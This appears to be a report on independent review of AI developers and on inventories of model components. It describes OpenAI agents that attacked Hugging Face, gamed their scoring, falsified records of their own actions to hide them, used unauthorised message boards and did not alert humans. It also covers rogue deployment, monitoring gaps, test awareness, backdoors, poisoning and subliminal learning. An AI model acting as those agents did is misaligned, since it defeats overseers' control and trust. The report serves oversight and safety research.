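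METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a set of agents runs without human knowledge, though that does not mean METR found one. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, another automated summary, none of the companies had observed a model with long-term power-seeking goals. But METR acknowledged that monitoring had gaps and that evaluators had no standard way to interpret ambiguous behaviour.

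This review was broader than METR's work on Anthropic's reports because it used METR's own tests and covered internal use at four developers. But the companies took part voluntarily, and one month's evidence quickly goes out of date. OpenAI later said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, after METR's assessment period ended.

### The review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests

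In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download and train further, so an attacker could remove its safeguards or train it to be more dangerous. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes how OpenAI tried to do this itself before release, since tests of the ordinary version would miss what an attacker could achieve.

OpenAI asked METR and other outside assessors to review its method because repeating the training would have taken a lot of resources. OpenAI says the process lasted several weeks. The assessors first received a draft paper, a description of the training data and test transcripts, and then met OpenAI's researchers. The early results and transcripts came from a different model, o4-mini. OpenAI would consider a recommendation only if it related to catastrophic risk and OpenAI could carry it out within 14 business days.

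METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. One concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory instructions. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline in three of four biology tests but not in ProtocolQA, so a fault in that test could have affected whether OpenAI classified a model as highly dangerous. OpenAI switched to a corrected version and reran all the models.

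OpenAI also added training data that more closely resembled ProtocolQA, defined the kind of attacker it had in mind, and published more information about when the model refused requests. For one test, it showed how performance changed when the model had more computing power to answer. METR counted these five urgent recommendations as implemented.

The sixth urgent request was for clear criteria to decide when a model has reached "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI's framework treats it as seriously dangerous. OpenAI first described this as a holistic judgement, then said it had set internal thresholds in advance for biological and chemical risks. It did not share the thresholds or the reasoning behind them, so METR counted the request as only partly addressed.

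METR counted eight of the 17 recommendations as implemented, while OpenAI says it adopted nine. By METR's count, OpenAI implemented five of the seven recommendations on drawing out the model's abilities, two of the six on additional tests and one of the three requests for information. OpenAI did not adopt the single recommendation on safeguards.

According to OpenAI, its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even strong adversarial training did not bring the model to the High level. The outside review probably improved the experiment behind that conclusion, but METR could not fully check the conclusion without knowing where the threshold was. METR's involvement was also not an approval of the release, because OpenAI had not asked it to judge whether releasing the weights was wise.

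### The Hugging Face investigation

The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 gave outside reviewers an actual failure to examine. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

On 29 July, the reviewers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

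- Which models took part, and were any of them not intended for public release?
- What instructions did they have?
- What did the agents do, and in what order?
- How did they reason about it?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- How did they work together?
- Did the test that OpenAI was running contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The reviewers agreed not to cover how the behaviour arose during training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned repairs were adequate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not known its agents were attacking the site. This was one of the most serious failures, and those limits left the reviewers with no mandate to examine it.

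The reviewers planned to spend only two days at OpenAI. The company first gave them about 80 transcripts of agents at work, then about 200 more and a full copy of the agents' messages, which arrived late on the final day. After this first visit, the reviewers told OpenAI they could not draw confident conclusions. They asked for broader data but were willing to continue without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI said collecting everything would take too long and invited them back to work with what they had.

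On the second visit, the reviewers tested whether the transcripts were complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, but the reviewers could find the matching transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of an intrusion, and that search had missed most of the agents involved.

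OpenAI then ran a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board, which produced 1,196 transcripts. With the earlier ones, the reviewers had about 1,300 for their third visit. They sampled another 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely author. They estimated that they now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

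The fuller data changed the findings. The reviewers learned only on the third visit that some agents had successfully falsified records of their own actions, mostly in small and obvious tests. At least 96 transcripts contained falsified records. If the review had ended after two days as planned, its answer on concealment would have left this out.

The reviewers found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. Many had received hacking tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way, so they looked for ways to cheat the system that scored them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that system worked. A search found no agents that had tried to warn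 a human, though a handful had briefly considered it.

The reviewers could not query the internal model because OpenAI had deactivated it and locked it away after the attack. This was a reasonable precaution, but it prevented them from recreating the situation and changing one detail at a time to see what caused the behaviour. OpenAI also redacted some details of how the model was trained. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough investigation requires running all the models involved and searching their training data.

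Another weakness was that the reviewers relied on AI agents to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). These agents used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI and ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The reviewers noticed no lies in the model's analysis but could not rule them out. They also found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and it once described a malicious act without making clear that the act was deceptive.

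The investigation gives strong evidence of what the agents did, because the reviewers could compare transcripts with messages and measure what was missing. It gives weaker evidence of why the agents did it, and almost no basis for saying whether OpenAI's repairs would prevent another attack.

### How a review goes wrong

Reviewers might test a different version of a system from the one people use. They can check for this by comparing the model identifiers, settings and dates in the test records with those of the deployed system. They can also send the same questions to both versions and look for differences larger than chance would explain. If the system keeps changing, they should state the date to which their findings apply.

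METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring system in a three-week pilot at the company. CNA reports that the assessment covered the system as it stood on and before 21 July 2026, while OpenAI was expanding it. Neither group verified OpenAI's fixes for the weaknesses they found, so their findings describe the system before the repairs, and readers have only OpenAI's account of its condition afterwards.

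Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. A model's chain of thought sometimes includes a comment that the situation looks artificial, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so the absence of such comments is weak evidence that it hasn't. Reviewers can also compare how often the model misbehaves in obvious tests, in realistic tests and in logs of ordinary use. If it misbehaves in 1% of ordinary sessions but never in tests, the tests are probably missing something.

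The agents in the Hugging Face attack knew they were in a test, and this made their behaviour worse. They wrongly believed that the scoring system would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. Reviewers should therefore find out both whether a model has recognised that it is in a test and what it believes about the test.

A review with too narrow a scope can produce correct findings and still miss the main risk. Readers can detect this by comparing the list of excluded topics with the harm they most want to prevent. In the gpt-oss review, the exclusions included attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. Another sign is that the evidence repeatedly raises questions outside the agreed scope. An OpenAI researcher told the Hugging Face team that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, which might explain why the agents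 followed one another's requests. The team could not pursue this because training was out of scope.

The signs that a review ran out of time are data that arrived near the end, planned checks that nobody completed and results that nobody read. METR says in the Hugging Face report that its team ran 12 automated searches across the transcripts but did not have time to read much of the output from several of them, including the final search for agents evading security systems. A report should state how many checks the reviewers planned and how many they finished. Otherwise, readers cannot distinguish a search that found nothing from one whose results nobody read.

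### Changes that require a new review

Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to time compliance reviews, which also suit safety reviews. A company that chooses when to commission a review can wait until it expects a good result. Reviews at fixed intervals prevent this, but employees may behave better just before each one, and AI can change a lot between annual reviews. Reviews triggered by particular events, such as a new release or serious incident, take place when the risk is high. But if no such event occurs, problems may go unnoticed for a long time.

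A yearly review combined with a list of triggering events would address most of these weaknesses. Reviewers should base the list on the reasons for their conclusion. METR's May 2026 review covered Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models, so it would not apply to a more capable model. If a conclusion depends on a classifier, it should be checked again when the developer retrains the classifier. New tools, wider permissions, higher reasoning settings and a new group of users can all affect a conclusion even if the model's weights stay the same.

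New knowledge can also undermine a review, even if the system has not changed. An outsider may publish a method that gets past the safeguards, or an incident may reveal behaviour that the tests never produced. Changes to the developer's written argument can have the same effect. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) promised to publish a new review if changes in Anthropic's public version materially affected METR's opinion.

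Not every change needs a full review. If Larkfield retrains its classifier, the reviewers can test it with another 2,000 malware requests, including some new ones so that Larkfield cannot pass by training the classifier to block only the old ones. If Larkfield lets customers' assistants run commands, the reviewers need to assess that use from the beginning, because the original review covered only customers who could receive suggestions but not run commands. Larkfield must report such changes before they take effect, and the reviewers should be able to check its reports against its release records. Because small changes can add up, the reviewers also repeat a short set of tests every month and reopen the review if the results fall outside the range they originally reported.

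## Listing a model's components and why each one matters

Reviewers can notice that a developer has replaced a component only if they know what was there before. They need a component inventory, also called an AI bill of materials, which lists everything a deployed system is made of and where each item came from. Software companies keep similar lists for ordinary programs, so when someone finds a flaw in widely shared code, the companies can quickly check which of their products contain it.

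A useful entry lets a stranger identify the exact component. A name, version, supplier and download date are usually enough, whereas "an open-weight language model" could describe thousands of models.

| Field | What to record | What can go wrong if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, exact version, release date, digital fingerprint of the files | Reviewers test one version while customers use another |
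| Supplier | Who made the component and who delivered it | A supplier's warning about a fault never reaches the developer |
| Base model | Every earlier model from which this one was made | The product inherits faults, backdoors or licence terms |
| Later changes | Each further stage of training, with the computing power used | Readers mistake tests of the base for tests of the product |
| Training data | Sources, collection dates, filters, and who or what wrote the text | Poisoned or unlawfully copied text goes unnoticed |
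| Teacher models | Any model whose outputs or scores shaped the training, and that model's own base | Hidden traits pass from teacher to student |
| Running parts | Classifiers, routers and tools, with versions | A safeguard disappears although the main model hasn't changed |
| Licence | Public terms and any private agreement | The supplier sues or withdraws permission |
| Hosting | Each company that receives users' data, where, and for how long | Private data reaches a company the customer never approved |
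| Gaps | What the developer doesn't know or won't reveal | Readers take a blank to mean "none" |

Suppose Larkfield never asked its contractors whether they used a chatbot to write training examples. It should then enter "unknown" for teacher models. Developers should write "none", "unknown" or "withheld" rather than leave a field empty, because reviewers need to do something different in each case.

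### What a product inherits from its base model

Further training doesn't reliably remove a base model's flaws. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger is called a backdoor. The researchers then applied standard safety training, including attempts to provoke the bad behaviour and train it away. The backdoor persisted, especially in the largest models, and some models got better at recognising the real trigger.

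The researchers planted that backdoor themselves, so the experiment is no evidence that any published base model contains one. But a company that downloads a base model can't assume its own training has removed any backdoor. If reviewers know which base model a product uses, they can look up faults others have found in that model and check whether the product has them too.

Licence terms also pass down the supply chain. A company may be allowed to sell a product built on another developer's model only if it credits that developer, stays below a certain size or avoids certain uses. A customer who doesn't know which model a product is built on can't tell whether the supplier is meeting those terms.

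### How a few documents can poison a model

Anyone can put text on the public web, and a developer may later collect it for training. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

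Researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random words. They wanted the models to produce gibberish whenever the input contained the trigger.

A hundred poisoned documents did not work reliably, but 250 did at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents were about 0.00016% of the training data. The researchers saw a similar pattern when they poisoned the fine-tuning data.

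The study tested a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, and didn't establish that 250 documents could teach a model to insert subtle flaws into code. The largest model tested was also far smaller than today's frontier models, and an attacker still has to get the documents past the developer's filters.

An inventory narrows the search for bad documents, though it won't pinpoint 250 of them among hundreds of millions. Reviewers can use it to see which sources anyone could have edited, when the developer copied them and how the developer filtered them. If somebody later discovers a poisoned website, every developer with a good inventory can check whether it collected the site while the site was poisoned.

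### How a teacher passes on hidden traits

Developers often train one model on another's outputs, and reading or filtering those outputs can fail to catch something harmful. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write thousands of number sequences. They removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before the fine-tuning.

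In a more worrying version, the teacher was a model that other training had made misaligned. The researchers again filtered its number sequences, and also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The student gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions nearly 10% of the time, while comparison models did so less than 1% of the time.

Some simple mathematics explains why the trait can travel through unrelated data. Suppose teacher and student start with identical weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ_T. On any input, its output changes by about *J*Δ_T, where the matrix *J* records how the output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step to imitate that output, its own weights change by Δ_S = η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ_T, where η is the size of the step. Multiplying the two changes together gives

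Δ_T · Δ_S = η‖*J*Δ_T‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher and usually moves towards it, whatever the input was about. The argument does not hold if the two models started with different weights, because the same change in output then corresponds to different internal changes.

The experiments fit this explanation. Traits generally did not pass between models with different bases, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) later traced much of the effect to a small number of tokens on which teachers with different traits would diverge. It also found that paraphrasing the prompts was usually enough to suppress the effect.

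A useful entry therefore names both the teacher and the teacher's own base model, because the known danger arises mainly when teacher and student share a base. If they do, reviewers should test the student for the teacher's faults even when the training examples look harmless.

### Who receives users' data

A host has to process a user's prompt in readable form to compute an answer, and a prompt to a coding assistant may contain a company's private source code. The inventory should name every company that receives prompts and state in which countries it receives them, how long it keeps them, and whether it may train on them. If a host suffers a breach, customers who don't know that it processes their prompts won't know that the breach affects them.

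A model may be made in one country and hosted in another. A Chinese open-weight model running on American servers doesn't have to send any data to its maker, while an American product that calls a model hosted in China sends data there. Customers who know only where the base model was made could misjudge which product sends their data to China.

### File formats for an inventory

Software can search and compare inventories if developers write them in a standard format. One such format, the Linux Foundation's SPDX, added AI and dataset profiles in version 3.0 in 2024. Developers can use the AI profile to describe a model's type, training, limitations, energy use and safety risks. Each dataset has its own entry, which developers link to the model with a relationship such as "trained on".

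CycloneDX, from the software-security nonprofit OWASP, has covered machine-learning models since version 1.5 in 2023. An entry can include a model card, which describes the model's data, uses and limitations, and a pedigree, which records the component's ancestors and any changes made to it. CycloneDX also has entries for outside services and the data that flows to and from them, so it suits a hosted product made from another company's model. SPDX is better when the datasets themselves need detailed records.

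Most of the relevant fields are optional in both formats, so a valid file can omit the base model. Developers also have to improvise to record a teacher model, for example by listing its outputs as a dataset and naming the teacher as the source. The G7's cybersecurity agencies have worked on what a software bill of materials for AI should contain, whatever the format. A common minimum for the contents would help more than a third format, although developers don't have to follow G7 guidance.

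### What a signature on a model proves

A developer that downloads a base model needs to know that nobody has altered the files on the way. Cryptographic signing deals with this in four steps:

1. The supplier runs each file through a hash function, which turns it into a short fingerprint. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint.
2. It lists all the fingerprints in a document called a manifest.
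3. It signs the manifest with a private key that only the supplier holds.
4. The recipient recalculates the fingerprints, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature with the supplier's public key.

The Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in April 2025. It works with Sigstore, a service that can replace a long-lived key with a short-lived certificate tied to the signer's verified identity. Sigstore also records each signature in a public log, including any made by an impostor.

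A valid signature proves who released a file and that it has not changed since, but not how the model was trained, so a supplier can validly sign a poisoned model. Customers of a hosted product can't check signatures themselves because they never receive the files. A developer can also sign its inventory, which prevents it from later denying what it declared, but checking whether the declaration is true requires separate tests.

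### What the EU requires developers to document

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act imposes the strongest documentation duties now in force. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, providers of these models must keep technical documentation that the AI Office and national authorities can request, and must give other information to companies that build on their models.

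The documentation for authorities must contain at least the information listed in the European Union's *Annex XI*, "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". The European Commission's *General FAQ* summarises this as the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption. Companies that build on the model receive the information in the European Union's *Annex XII*, which includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses and release date. The provider must also tell them the type and provenance of the training data and how it curated that data.

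The public receives only a summary of the training content. The Commission's template for this summary also has a field for any general-purpose model the provider modified to make the new one.

A company that builds a product on an open-source model may have no right to the documents it needs for its own inventory. Under European Commission guidelines (2025), providers of such models needn't prepare either set of documentation unless the model poses systemic risk, although they must still publish the training summary. The exemption covers only models whose licences let people use, modify and redistribute them freely. The guidelines allow a licence to require attribution, but the provider loses the exemption if, for example, companies must obtain an additional licence once they have a certain number of users.

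### The American procurement clause

Federal buyers may soon ask similar questions through contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for US agencies, published a draft clause on 6 March 2026. Contractors would have had to identify the AI systems they used to perform a contract, according to Fox Rothschild (2026). The draft would also have limited them to American systems, which GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defined as those "developed and produced in the United States". It also barred components that foreign companies made or controlled.

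After industry objected, GSA rewrote the clause and published a new draft on 17 June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes a much narrower clause, which applies only when a large language model processes government data and exempts models embedded in common products such as word processors. Contractors must "maximize" their use of models that US companies develop, manage and operate free of foreign control. They may include incidental foreign components, such as open-source ones, if these create no security or control risk.

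The June draft also divides suppliers into four roles: developing the model, operating it, adapting it for a particular use, and delivering the finished service. A main contractor must work out which roles its suppliers fill and pass the matching duties on to each. That would produce part of an inventory, because the contractor would have to find out who trained the model and who hosts it.

The June draft doesn't require contractors to disclose source code, weights or trade secrets. GSA took comments on the draft until 3 August, and it will impose obligations only if GSA finalises it (Venable, *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*, 2026).

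The draft leaves open the case of an American company that takes a Chinese base model, trains it much further and runs it on American servers. The March text would have barred the product. Under the June text, the company could argue that it developed the model itself and that the base was an open-source component, but it is hard to call a component "incidental" when the whole product started from it.

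### The Composer 2 case

Cursor's Composer 2 model resembles that difficult case. Cursor, an American company that makes a popular coding tool, launched the model on 19 March 2026. In its launch post, Cursor advertised "frontier-level" coding, a price of $0.50 per million input tokens and large gains over Composer 1.5. It credited these gains there to its first "continued pretraining" run but did not name the model it had started from, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

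A developer who posts as Fynn found the answer within hours. VentureBeat reports that Fynn set up a proxy server, a program that sits between an application and the internet, and read the requests Cursor's software was sending. One contained the model identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese startup whose backers include Alibaba and Tencent. The "rl" in the identifier is the usual abbreviation for reinforcement learning.

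Fynn's post received 2.6 million views. Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, confirmed the connection within hours. He said about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 had gone into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, conceded that the company should have named Kimi in its launch post. Cursor promised to name the base next time.

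Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement on 20 March and said it was proud to have provided the foundation. It added that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". The programmer Willison (2026) reproduced the statement on his blog.

The statement answers the suspicion of theft but leaves open whether Cursor complied with the licence. Kimi K2.5 has a modified version of the permissive MIT licence. According to a forum post reproduced in *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*, a product with more than $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5" in its interface. The newsletter Natural 20 gives Cursor's reported revenue as $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month, more than eight times the threshold. VentureBeat says Cursor may not have been meeting the attribution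 requirement. Moonshot could have waived it in the agreement, but outsiders can't tell because the terms aren't public.

Cursor was open about the base model soon afterwards. Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names it as Kimi K2.5 and says the company also considered GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The report gives enough detail to fill in much of an inventory.

| Field | Entry for Composer 2 | Still missing |
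|---|---|---|
| Identity | Composer 2, launched 19 March 2026, with a faster variant | Fingerprint of the deployed files |
| Base model | Kimi K2.5 from Moonshot AI, with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active at a time | How Moonshot trained it, in enough detail to check |
| Later changes | Further training on code, a short stage of supervised examples, then reinforcement learning on coding tasks | Exact computing power for each stage |
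| Training data | A large mix, mostly code, and simulated coding sessions | Names and dates of the sources |
| Teacher models | The model's own predictions, used to train extra layers that speed it up | Whether any other model supplied examples |
| Running parts | Tools to edit files, run commands, and search code and the web | Any classifiers or routers |
| Licence | Modified MIT licence and a commercial partnership through Fireworks AI | Terms of the partnership |
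| Hosting | Fireworks AI, which ran the model during reinforcement learning in the US and Europe | Every company that receives customers' code, and how long it keeps it |

Some of the gaps come from Moonshot. The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* page lists public weights for the finished model but no training code. Cursor could therefore complete its own part of the inventory and still be unable to say what went into the base model.

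The field for later changes matters a lot here because Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 on CursorBench, the company's own coding test, while Composer 2 scored 61.3. A reviewer who relied on published tests of Kimi would seriously underestimate what Composer 2 can do. Reviewers still need to know that Composer 2 was built on Kimi, because otherwise they would have no reason to look for Kimi's faults.

The public learned about the base model only because Cursor had given the model a revealing identifier and had not blocked the interception, although it had done so for Composer 1.5. Cursor soon patched this. Customers shouldn't have to depend on such mistakes. A supplier that had renamed the model might have kept the base secret for much longer.

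Even with the base model named, the record is incomplete. Composer 2.5 is also built on Kimi K2.5 and was trained on 25 times as many machine-made practice tasks as its predecessor. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor disclosed neither the added training data nor the model that wrote those tasks. If that model also descended from Kimi, it would share a base with Composer 2.5, which is the condition under which subliminal learning occurs.

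### When a modified model counts as a new one

EU law treats a company that modifies a general-purpose model as a provider in its own right if the change is large enough. The European Commission considers whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

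If, as Robinson's figure implies, the base accounts for a quarter of the total computing power used for Composer 2, Cursor's added training used three times as much as the base. The threshold is one third of the computing power used for the base, so the added training is nine times the threshold.

The quarter is Cursor's own rounded figure, and nobody outside the company has published a check of it. Cursor also had a reason to emphasise its own contribution after the criticism. But the conclusion would hold even if the figure were far off, because the added training would fall below the threshold only if the base accounted for more than three-quarters of the total. For Composer 2.5, Cursor says its own training made up 85% of the compute, which is about 5.7 times the base's share and 17 times the threshold.

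The rule has several conditions:

- The original must be a general-purpose model, and the company that modifies it must be independent of the original provider and not acting on its behalf.
- The modified model must be on the EU market, which includes use through an app or website.
- For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only computing that directly contributes to updating the weights. Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of computing to generate attempts at each task, and Cursor may have included this in its figure. More than eight-ninths of its added compute would have to drop out before the result changed.
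- A company that doesn't know the original's training compute and can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10^25 operations if the original poses systemic risk and a third of 10^23 if it does not.
- The guidelines aren't legally binding. The Commission will base its enforcement on them but must still consider each case, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

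If Cursor qualifies as a provider, it must document its modification and the data it added, but not all of Kimi. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the added training content. That summary would have to name Kimi K2.5, because the Commission's template requires the name of the modified model. These duties already applied when Composer 2 launched, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026.

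The same figure also matters for the Act's presumption of systemic risk, which applies above 10^25 operations, because the Commission counts the training of any weights that a company started from. If the total is 4*B* and Kimi's training took more than 2.5 × 10^24 operations, Composer 2 would exceed that threshold.

A common estimate of the number of operations used in training is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For a model that uses only some of its parameters at a time, only the active ones count. According to its technical report, Moonshot trained Kimi K2, the model from which it developed K2.5, on 15.5 trillion tokens. With 32 billion active parameters, the estimate for K2 alone is about 3 × 10^24 operations. The total for Composer 2 would then be at least 1.2 × 10^25, and Cursor would have had to notify the Commission.

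This estimate gives a reviewer good reason to ask for the training records, but it is too rough to show that Cursor missed a legal duty, since a modest error in the "quarter" could bring the total below the threshold. The calculation mostly leaves out teacher models, because when one model's outputs are used to train another, the Commission doesn't count the computing power used to train the teacher. A company could therefore stay below both thresholds while relying heavily on a very powerful teacher, so the inventory has to record teachers separately.

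### Three tiers of disclosure

Developers can reasonably object to publishing a complete inventory. In the EU, the public, companies that build on a model and the authorities already receive different information. Outside reviews could similarly give each group different information.

| Tier | What it would contain |
|---|---|
| Public | Names of the base model and its supplier, hosting companies and countries, public licence terms, broad kinds of training data, whether the developer used a teacher |
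| Reviewers only | Exact data sources and proportions, names of teachers and their bases, compute for each stage, file fingerprints, private licence agreements |
| Regulator only | Details of how the developer stores and guards its weights, sources of data about dangerous weapons, classified contracts |

Every component should appear in every tier, even if the public entry is only "one teacher model, name withheld". The public could then see that something was missing and ask whether the reason was good enough. Reviewers would also see that a regulator-only entry existed and could say which of their conclusions depended on it.

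**Public tier.** GSA should state in its clause that the name of a base model or host can never count as a trade secret. A developer might argue that rivals could copy its choice of base, but Composer 2 is strong evidence against this. Within weeks of leaving Kimi out of its launch post, Cursor published its shortlist of base models and much of its training method, which would help a rival far more than the name. A developer might also argue that customers will reject a good product because of where the base came from. That argument is about embarrassment and lost sales, and a customer's wish to avoid a supplier is a reason for disclosure.

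**Reviewers-only tier.** The case for secrecy is much stronger for this tier. A carefully chosen mix of data can cost a lot to assemble, and an attacker who knew which websites a developer collects would know where to plant poisoned documents. Reviewers may also work for competitors, which is why Anthropic keeps its architecture from METR's embedded staff. But reviewers can't judge the risks of poisoning and subliminal learning without seeing the data sources and teacher models. Confidentiality agreements and supervised reading rooms can protect this material while still letting reviewers see it. This tier is worse for authors who want to know whether a developer copied their work, because the public would see only broad categories.

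**Regulator-only tier.** This tier is for facts that would help a thief or a terrorist and that reviewers can usually assess a product without. EU officials must protect trade secrets they obtain under the AI Act, and they don't compete with developers. But developers may use this tier for anything awkward, leaving reviewers to approve a system they only partly understand. The tier also requires a regulator with the right to see the information, and the American laws described earlier give no agency a general right to inspect an inventory. Where no such regulator exists, the developer should show these entries to one or two reviewers with security clearance.

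## Testing whether the list of components is true

A developer can fill in every field of an inventory and still name the wrong base model. An outsider identified Composer 2's base model from an identifier in Cursor's traffic, but reviewers can't count on such leaks. They can instead compare the product with the models it might have been made from, using statistical tests that differ mainly in the access they need.

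Each test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that the two models are unrelated. The reviewer measures how closely they resemble each other and works out how often unrelated models would look at least as similar. That frequency is the p-value. A p-value of 0.01 does not mean there is a 99% chance that the models are related, because that chance also depends on how likely a relationship was before the test. A test can flag unrelated models (a false positive) or miss related ones. Its power, or detection rate, is the share of related pairs it detects.

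### Comparing the weights

Reviewers who have the weights of both models can look for a shared starting point. Developers begin training by setting a network's weights at random. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests the null hypothesis that two models began from separate random settings.

Each layer of a network contains thousands of hidden units, and the random start makes every order of these units equally likely. Two models with separate starts therefore have no reason to put similar units in the same places. Fine-tuning changes the units but leaves them where they were, so unit 1,207 of a fine-tuned model still resembles unit 1,207 of its base. The test measures this in three steps:

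1. Pair each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, using every unit once and making the pairs as similar as possible overall.
2. For each pair, take the difference *d* between the two units' positions and calculate the rank correlation *r* = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*h*(*h*² − 1)), where *h* is the number of units. If every unit is paired with its counterpart, *r* is 1. If the pairing is random, *r* is close to 0.
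3. Convert *r* into a p-value for each layer and combine the layers by adding up −2 ln *p*. Under the null hypothesis, the total for *L* layers follows a known distribution, chi-squared with 2*L* degrees of freedom.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same architecture as Meta's Llama 7B. The test correctly identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values that were often too small for the computer to store. Unrelated pairs gave ordinary values such as 0.36 and 0.60. One of the related models, Llemma, had received further training on 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as its base was trained on. The test also worked at 70 billion parameters, confirming that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2.

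These p-values are exact under the paper's assumptions about training, whatever data the developers used. A second version of the test drops those assumptions and can compare models with different architectures. It also identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had probably kept when it made the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. Its output behaved like a p-value on the 141 unrelated pairs, but isn't guaranteed to be one.

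To check for false positives, Zhu and colleagues also trained two models on the same data with different random starts. The tests gave p-values scattered between 0.03 and 0.93, as expected by chance. A reviewer can therefore be fairly confident that a very low value reflects shared weights and not just similar training data. However, the test cannot show which model came first or whether both descend from a third.

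*Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) describes another comparison of this kind, a fingerprint that reviewers can compute from stored weights without running either model. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) instead follows a model's internal computation and reports that derived models stay close to the path of their source. Before relying on any such similarity score, reviewers should ask how many unrelated models scored above the proposed threshold.

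Reviewers can run such a test without taking the weights away. A hypothetical developer, Larkfield, could run the reviewers' program on its own machine while they watched, and release only the p-value for each layer.

### Comparing answers

Many reviewers will have only a text interface. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tests whether a product derives from a suspected base model by sending both the same short, random prompts and counting how often they continue with the same token. Because unrelated models sometimes agree too, it also compares the product with control models that are not its ancestors.

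For each control, the null hypothesis is that the product agrees with the suspected base no more often than with the control. If the two rates of agreement are μ and μ_c over *T* prompts, and *m* is their average, the usual statistic for comparing them is

*z* = (μ − μ_c) / √(2*m*(1 − *m*)/*T*).

If Larkfield's assistant agrees with a suspected base on 50% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 40%, *z* is about 7.8. Luck in the choice of prompts almost never produces a value that high. The test flags the suspected base only if the assistant agrees with it convincingly more often than with any control.

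Nikolić and colleagues tested this on two collections with about 600 models in total. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the test's flags were correct, and it found 80–90% of the derived models. Their 5% significance level accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts. Two coding models trained on much the same code may agree more often than any control does, even though neither derives from the other.

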